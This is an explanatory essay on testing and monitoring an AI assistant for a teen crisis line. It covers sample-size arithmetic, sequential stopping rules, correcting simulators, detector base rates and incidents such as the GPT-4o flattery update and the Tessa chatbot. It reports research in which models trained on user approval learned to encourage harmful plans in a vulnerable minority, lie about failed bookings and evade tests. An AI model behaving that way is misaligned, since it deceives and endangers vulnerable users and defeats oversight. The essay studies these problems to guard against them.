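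By the same rule, AMIE's 100 chats without a safety stop are consistent with a true stop rate of up to 3%, or about 6% for each of the two models used. Its ten-patient pilot alone was consistent with a rate of up to 26%. Even with perfect results, the opening stages of Utah's pilots could rule out only failure rates above roughly 3% with 100 cases, or 1% with 250.

The limit is a worst case, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that it ignores everything known beforehand, and that deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when people rely on them later. They would combine the new data with a stated prior belief. For example, the charity might count all its earlier testing as 200 clean conversations with real teenagers. After 100 actual clean conversations, its limit would be about 3/300, or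 1%, instead of 3%. This is more candid than pretending to know nothing, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of 200. Because simulated users can be poor predictors of real ones, an independent reviewer should probably choose that number, and the charity should also publish the limit calculated without it.

If the plan requires zero harms, some good assistants will also fail. An assistant that causes harm in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in 3,000 conversations. If one harm occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the charity would need about 4,700 conversations to support the same claim.

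### Why 3,000 conversations may not be enough

The calculation so far assumes that the charity notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the charity's reviewers catch 70% of harms, they will observe harms at a rate of 0.7p, so the charity needs 3,000 / 0.7, or about 4,300 conversations. The charity could estimate the 70% by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If reviewers cannot recognise a harm, as with the girl who typed "ok thanks", no number of clean transcripts will rule it out.

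The rate in a small group can also be much higher than the overall limit. The rule of three works for subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but n must then be the size of the subgroup. If the riskiest teenagers make up 5% of users and each user has one conversation, the charity needs 60,000 users to include 3,000 of them. A clean record with 3,000 users overall would cover only about 150 of the riskiest teenagers, for whom the rate could still be as high as 2%.

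Conversations with the same teenager aren't independent either. If the assistant understands her slang on Monday, it will probably understand it on Thursday. Survey statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is how strongly results for the same user resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The charity's 3,000 conversations then count as about 1,070, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.28%. Statisticians devised this formula for averages, so it is only a rough guide when the count is zero.

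The three corrections multiply. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of harms and each user has ten conversations. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 among the riskiest 5% of teenagers, the charity needs 3,000 / 0.7 × 2.8 = 12,000 conversations with that group. Those conversations would take 1,200 of the riskiest teenagers, and therefore 24,000 users in all, which is more than most charities could supervise.

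### Checking the results as they come in

Review would begin before all 3,000 conversations are complete. One serious harm halts the stage. Statistics matter more for more common faults, such as replies that make a volunteer step in. A few of these are tolerable, and the charity has to decide how many to allow.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely because each one could produce a bad-looking result by chance. A single test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the risk grows to 14% with five tests on accumulating data and 37% with 100, and a false alarm is certain with endless testing. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, advised researchers planning up to ten analyses to stop only if a difference is significant at the 1% level.

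Other methods allow a check after every case. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes the *sequential probability ratio test* for one kind of adverse event. To use it, the charity chooses an acceptable rate of interventions by volunteers, say 1% of conversations, and an unacceptable one, say 4%. It then tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be at 4% than at 1%. Each intervention multiplies this ratio by 0.04 / 0.01 = 4, and each conversation without one multiplies it by 0.96 / 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

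If the charity accepts roughly a 5% chance of halting an acceptable assistant and a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable one, it halts the assistant when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Otherwise the stage continues.

| Interventions so far | Halt if they occur within the first | Pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 96 conversations |
| 1 | – | 142 conversations |
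| 2 | – | 188 conversations |
| 3 | 42 conversations | 234 conversations |
| 4 | 88 conversations | 280 conversations |

For a service like this one, a needless pause does much less harm than a missed fault. If the charity accepted a 20% chance of halting a good assistant, two interventions in the first 41 conversations would be enough to halt it.

The method saves less time when harm is rare. To choose between rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 with the original 5% error rates, the charity would need about 3,270 conversations without harm, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

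Some statisticians disagree that looking at the data more often changes the evidence. Bayesian analyses update a probability as data arrive, and *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials* notes that stopping rules don't affect these analyses. The disagreement is smaller in practice. *Practical Bayesian Guidelines for Small Randomized Oncology Trials* recommends stopping a treatment when the probability that it is too toxic passes a cutoff, usually between 80% and 95%. It also tells researchers to simulate the trial first and adjust the cutoff until the trial rarely stops safe treatments and usually stops unsafe ones.

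### The comparison with early drug trials

Early drug trials also expose a few people at a time to something unproven. In a dose-escalation trial, researchers start with a low dose and raise it only if the first patients tolerate it. In one version, *continual reassessment*, they re-estimate the relation between dose and side effects as results come in, and use the new estimate to choose the next dose.

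Researchers also use it with vulnerable people. *Adjusting perioperative methadone dose for elderly and fragile hip fracture patients (MetaHip-trial)* describes a planned trial of at most 40 patients. Once the trial has more than ten patients, it stops if there is over a 95% probability that even the lowest dose has a toxicity rate above 10%.

The charity can borrow the small groups, the written rules and the pauses. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy*, a protocol for patients with pancreatic cancer, suspends recruitment after six patients so that delayed complications have time to appear. A text line could likewise pause for a week after its first few users to learn what happened when they followed its advice.

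These trials' numbers can't be used for an assistant, because the trials look for common harms. In the radiotherapy trial, researchers expect complications in about 25% of patients and halt if two of the first three have them. *PIONEER-Panc*, a trial of new treatments for the same cancer, drops a treatment if 5 of 10 patients, 8 of 20 or 12 of 30 have serious side effects. In an example from *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004), a cancer drug permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven people take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Seven chats without harm on a text line would give almost no useful evidence, since nobody would consider releasing an assistant that harmed 31% of teenagers.

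Patients with a deadly cancer may also reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of treatment, but a girl worried about an exam has no reason to accept one.

A higher dose of a drug usually does more harm, so a safe result at one dose is evidence about all the lower ones. The assistant has no equivalent of a dose, because the charity's stages vary supervision. Reducing supervision removes the person who catches the assistant's errors, without making the assistant itself more harmful. A safe result from a stage in which a volunteer approves every reply is therefore weak evidence about what happens when nobody checks them.

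### Correcting many simulated users with a few real ones

Real conversations are scarce and simulated ones are easy to produce, so if the two were simply pooled, the simulator's errors would outweigh the real data. Even fairly accurate predictions can mislead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

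*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the real people to measure the simulator's error and then subtracts it. Let Y be 1 if a real teenager tells the assistant about a worry and 0 if she doesn't. Let f be the same result for a simulated teenager with her profile. With n real people and N further profiles that only the simulator plays, the estimate is

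(average of f over the N profiles) − (average of f − Y over the n real people).

In an invented example, the charity has 10,000 anonymous profiles of its users, and 55% of the simulated teenagers built from them mention their worry. Of 100 real participants, 42% mention theirs, but the simulator predicts 58% for the same group. The simulator is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 16 = 39%. This is slightly below the 42% from the real participants alone because the simulator predicts that these 100 are slightly more likely to mention their worry than the charity's users in general.

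The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N).

The simulator's value here depends on how well it predicts which teenagers will talk. Being 16 points too high on average does no harm, because the correction removes that error. The table compares a simulator that is right about 80 of the 100 participants with one that is right about 50, which is no better than guessing. Both are 16 points too high on average.

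| Method | Margin with the 80% simulator | Margin with the 50% simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Real people alone | ±9.7 points | ±9.7 points |
| Full correction | ±8.2 points | ±13.5 points |
| Weighted correction | ±7.4 points | ±9.7 points |

With the poor simulator, the full correction makes the estimate less precise because it adds noise. The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies every f by a weight, λ, that shrinks towards zero when the simulator predicts badly. At zero, the estimate uses only the data from real people, so a poor simulator adds almost no precision. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the simulator is biased.

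Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the intervals in *PPI++* are guaranteed to improve on those from real people alone only when the sample is large, because a small sample must provide both the answer and the weight. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between predictions and real results must exceed 1/√(n − 2) before the method helps, which is about 0.10 with 100 participants and 0.24 with 20. Choosing λ from the same people also introduces some bias and can make the margin look too small. The charity can avoid both problems by splitting the participants in half and using each half to set the weight for the other, though the simulator must then be somewhat better to be worth using.

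The gains with simulated people have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Before correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced them. A weighted correction cut the error to between 3% and 5%, but the result gave at most as much information as 114 human answers. The full correction gave about a third less information, on average, than the 100 human answers alone. The models were small, and better ones might predict more, but no model can fully predict people's answers, because people answer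 the same question differently from one day to the next.

With a fixed number of human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got better estimates by using most of them to correct the simulator's results than by using them all to fine-tune it. But Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough people to measure the simulator's error still needs the simulator. The charity may often not need it. A 14% gain would save about 12 participants in 100, which is worthwhile only if the simulator already exists.

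The correction also works only if the real participants come from the same population as the profiles. Suppose the charity recruits 100 university students instead. If 60% of them mention a worry and the simulator predicts 58%, the simulator looks two points too low. The charity would then wrongly raise its estimate for teenagers from 55% to 57%, although the true figure might be 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use reweighting to extend the method to samples with a different mix of people. This is similar to the reweighting described earlier for stand-ins and has the same limits. As in any check of a simulator, the participants' data must not have been used to train it.

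The method is dangerous when harm is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 real participants comes to harm. If the simulator also predicts no harm, every f and every Y is zero, and the formula gives a harm rate of 0% with a margin of zero. The rule of three correctly allows for a rate of up to 3%.

### Faults that a small stage can find

The chance of seeing a fault at least once depends on how common it is:

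| True rate | 10 conversations | 100 conversations | 500 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A stage of 100 conversations will therefore almost certainly expose an opening question that one teenager in ten finds patronising. It can also show whether the basics of the service work, such as whether handovers reach a volunteer, replies arrive quickly enough and staff can keep up with the reading. These are good reasons to run small stages, since a handover that fails one time in ten would be disastrous at full scale.

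The stages can't rule out rare, severe harm. After 500 conversations without such harm, the rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, the assistant could harm 300 teenagers a year on a helpline that handles 50,000 conversations annually. The charity can't honestly call the assistant safe on that evidence.

The charity can learn more by studying the steps that lead to harm. Suppose 2% of conversations involve danger, the assistant misses 5% of those, and a tenth of the misses end in serious harm. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, and ruling out a higher rate by waiting for harm would take about 30,000 conversations. But during silent running, the charity could collect 300 dangerous conversations from about 15,000 ordinary ones without exposing anyone. If the assistant missed none of the 300, its miss rate would probably be below 1%. Like all silent running, this covers only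 danger that teenagers reveal to a volunteer.

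## Monitoring and updating the assistant after release

A harm too rare to show up in the early stages may first appear after release, when the charity has many more users and staff read only a sample of their chats. The charity then has to rely on signals it can collect without reading every chat.

| What to watch | What the charity can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis signals | Chats that software flags, and how many of them a volunteer confirms | Hints that the software doesn't recognise |
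| Dependence | Nightly use, longer chats, and users who stop mentioning friends | Teenagers who rely just as heavily on another chatbot |
| Complaints | Reports from teenagers, parents, teachers and volunteers | Users who don't realise that anything went wrong |
| Failed referrals | Handovers that nobody answers, and teenagers who leave before a volunteer arrives | Whether a teenager ever called the number the assistant gave her |
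| Outcomes outside the chat | Answers to a follow-up question that teenagers have agreed to receive | Teenagers who don't answer, who may be doing worst |

Monitoring can miss harms it wasn't set up to detect. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress. One of the first signs of trouble was puzzling emails to the company's leaders from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The reporters later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT.

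Heavy use is hard to interpret. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use it more. The charity should find out why a teenager comes back every night before counting that as a success.

### The arithmetic of detecting a rare crisis

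OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that these estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed.

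Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its *sensitivity*) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). The first row of the table shows the results for a million users, 0.15% of whom are at risk. The other rows show the results for a different detector setting or a different group of users.

| Per million users | At risk | Found | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
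|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| General chatbot, 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Crisis line with 2% at risk, 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |

Only 12% of the alerts in the first row are true, because 1% of the very large group who are safe is more people than 90% of the very small group in danger. The more sensitive setting finds 75 more people but produces about 40,000 more alerts, or more than 500 for each extra person found. The same detector would work far better for the charity than for a general chatbot, because a larger share of the charity's users are in danger. A supplier's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to the charity until it applies them to its own users.

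Estimates of the share of users in crisis are fragile for the same reason. If the detector's specificity were 99.1% and the developer believed it was 99%, the developer would subtract too many false alerts and estimate that 0.04% of users were at risk when the true share was 0.15%. Human reviewers can't settle every case either, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

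Someone also has to read the alerts, and at ChatGPT's size the detector in the first row would produce about nine million a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. The charity should work out how many alerts its volunteers can answer promptly before it sets its detector's threshold.

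### Referrals that go nowhere

A correct alert helps only if every later step works. Suppose the assistant flags 90% of the teenagers who are in danger, a volunteer picks up 90% of those handovers in time, and 70% of those teenagers are still in the chat. Then about 57% of the teenagers in danger (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7) reach a person. Improving detection to 99% would raise this to 62%, while keeping 90% of the teenagers in the chat would raise it to 73%.

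Companies publish little about these later steps. According to Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, outsiders don't know how long alerts take to reach parents or how often the system fails to send them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that found such failures.

An alert can also reach the wrong person. For the 15-year-old in the earlier example, a message to her father could be worse than no message. The charity should record where each referral went as well as whether it arrived.

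### Training on users' approval

After release, the charity will have thousands of ratings from real teenagers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when developers train an assistant on user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, another model rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the assistant to produce more of what got a thumbs-up.

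They tried this in four settings. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful plans, such as taking drugs, when users wanted support for them. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to play down the drawbacks of risky choices. It learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they could not see the error. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

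Realistically, not everyone would reward such replies, so the researchers then divided the therapy users into two groups. Most approved only of responsible answers. A minority, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while still giving everyone else good advice, which was the best way to earn approval from both groups. The result did not depend on describing those users as gullible.

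A fault like this is easy to miss. If staff read 100 random chats, there is a 13% chance that none involves the 2% minority. The model trained with that minority scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The obvious remedies also partly failed. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to catch.

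The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, so it doesn't show how many real people reward harmful replies. Testing with real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult. But the argument holds even if only a small group of real users behaves like the simulated ones, and a crisis line has reason to expect such a group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem in a product with hundreds of millions of real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that it praised hunger to someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

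The update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those users were also more likely to return each day. But some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no release test for flattery that could settle the question. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

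OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. One of the changes was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because it also measured what users liked. Testing an assistant with the simulator used to train it has a similar flaw.

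By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. The company kept it partly because it was better at maths, science and coding. The people running a service need to know that its fallback version is safe, not just older.

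OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good, and to announce small updates. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusions more. Some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI still faced pressure to please users. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%.

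### Later evidence on flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a small preference for agreement can grow in training. In the simplest case, a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its replies, and agreeing earns d more reward than correcting the user. After training with strength β, the share becomes

p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p).

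If p is 20% and d is 1, the share of agreeing replies rises to 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 2. If the model initially agreed only 0.1% of the time, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 2. The researchers propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop the share from rising. To do this, the charity would need to know which of a teenager's beliefs are false, and often it won't.

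People's preference for agreeable replies may be weaker than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was smaller in the other two, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. But for mistaken moral or personal claims in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, the gap was 23 percentage points.

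An assistant can learn to agree inappropriately even without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with judges whose rubrics emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The charity's rubric could have the same effect.

Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. If the charity let the assistant remember Monday's conversation, the assistant could ask the girl on Thursday how the talk with her parents went, but it might also become more likely to agree with her.

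A narrower kind of memory may help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. But nothing the girl wrote on Monday was a sign of danger, so such a system would probably not have made a note. The charity would also have to record any advice that could backfire.

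### Tessa

Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. They designed it to choose from prewritten replies. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues describe refining it for adult women at risk of developing a disorder. A 2021 study found that the chatbot could reduce women's concerns about weight and shape, according to a WIRED article reprinted by the Houston Herald. NEDA offered Tessa to the public from February 2022.

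That year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to write new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder considered the change part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the change and that it would not have approved it.

In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its human helpline, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It gave her a weekly weight-loss target and advised her to count calories, which can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

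An earlier warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorders charity sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks. Someone quickly removed that text, but Tessa stayed online. Cass's founder said the text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, while the researchers denied writing it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely rule-based, and describes a cheerful reply from an earlier version to a user who had expressed self-hatred. The original therefore had flaws, but the trials had not tested the new feature or whether Tessa was suitable for everyone who might turn to it when a helpline closed.

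### Evidence belongs to a version

A test result applies only to the setup tested, which includes the language model, its instructions, any documents or memory it uses, the danger detector, the handover procedure and the people the charity offers the assistant to. A single chat may involve more than one model; ChatGPT, for example, moves some sensitive conversations to a safer one.

Repeating every stage after every change would make improvement impossible, so the charity needs a rule for how far back to go.

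| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Page layout or helpline number | Check the whole referral route |
| Detector threshold | Silent running on real messages |
| Tone or instructions | Simulated users, then a short period with volunteers approving replies |
| New model, further training or memory | Simulated users, silent running, then volunteers approving replies |
| Generated replies in place of prewritten ones | The beginning, as a new assistant |
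| A new group of users | Volunteers approving replies for that group |

Several small changes made together should count as a large one, since the parts of the GPT-4o update had each looked harmless.

The charity might not know when its model has changed, because it probably rents the model from a company that can alter or replace it under the same name. A replacement could behave very differently. Transluce, a research organisation, tested 77 versions of AI systems with the same 157 simulated users and published the results in August 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

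The charity should ask for a dated version that the supplier won't alter, and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also run the same 300 test conversations every night. If bad replies rise from 6 to 18, something has probably changed, even if nobody announced it. A weekly set of questions about dieting might have revealed Tessa's new behaviour months before Maxwell did.

### Learning from conversations that have already happened

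The charity can learn from its existing chats without trying anything new on teenagers. Clinicians can read transcripts from users who have consented, preferably after the crisis has passed. Consent matters because users may not expect strangers to read their messages. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information.

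Reading chats at random is a poor way to find the crises that a detector misses. In the first row of the detector table, only about one unflagged user in 6,600 is at risk, so a reviewer who reads the chats of 1,000 of them has a 14% chance of finding even one at-risk user. Reviewers will find more by reading chats that fell just below the alert threshold, ended abruptly, or later led to a complaint.

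The charity can also *replay* old conversations with a new version. It gives the new version a transcript up to a certain point, asks for the next reply, and has clinicians compare it with the original. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a similar design, giving every model the same context and message and scoring one reply, so differences came from the models and not the users.

Replaying a recorded conversation stops working once the new assistant's reply differs in substance from the old one's. Suppose the old assistant asked the girl whether she had talked to her parents, and she wrote "yeah, last night". If the new one asks whether she feels safe at home, her recorded answer no longer fits. If one reply in five differs this much, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of ten-reply conversations remain usable to the end. The charity can restart from the original transcript at each turn, but this tests how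 the new version continues the old one's conversations. To estimate what the girl would have said next, it needs a simulated user, which introduces errors of its own.

Replay is therefore good for checking whether a new version recognises danger that a teenager has already mentioned and whether old mistakes have returned. Like silent running, it can't show whether she would confide in the new version.

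Incident reports can reveal faults that no single service has seen before. The OECD's incident monitor separates *incidents*, in which an AI system has caused harm, from *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. The charity should record both, since the complaint about Tessa's snack advice was a chance to act before anyone had proved harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, groups 46 reports about Tessa, including The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023). Other developers can learn from press reports that something went wrong, but these seldom include the model version, the instructions or the full chat. A useful report would include all three, with the user's details removed.

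### Privacy and detection

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). After her death, her case became an argument for detecting users at risk of suicide, because only the chatbot could have alerted someone. A human therapist may have a duty to act when a client is in danger. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

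The argument for privacy is also partly about safety, since people may confide in a chatbot because nobody else will find out, and they may stop if it reports them. When 88% of alerts are false, most of the people whose chats are read by a stranger are not in the danger the detector is meant to identify. Smith (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI should be as private as conversations with a therapist. OpenAI has also described plans for encryption that would keep chats unreadable even to the company, with automatic detection and human review only for critical risks. This would make it much harder for clinicians to look for crises that the software missed.

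One compromise is to let people choose, before they have a crisis, who will be told about it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person, and trained staff aim to review the case within an hour. Any message to the contact leaves out what the user wrote. This protects privacy well, but only for people who have someone to nominate and think of doing so in advance.

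How sensitive a detector should be depends on what happens after an alert. In the first row of the detector table, there are about seven false alerts for each true one, so alerts are worthwhile only if helping one person in danger outweighs the harm of seven mistakes. Those mistakes are easy to accept if a volunteer joins the chat, which teenagers on a crisis line expect anyway, but much harder to accept if police arrive at the door or a parent learns what a child wrote. The charity could bring in a volunteer on weak evidence but require a person to confirm a serious danger before contacting anyone outside the service. It could also ask the girl which people she trusts before choosing whom to call.
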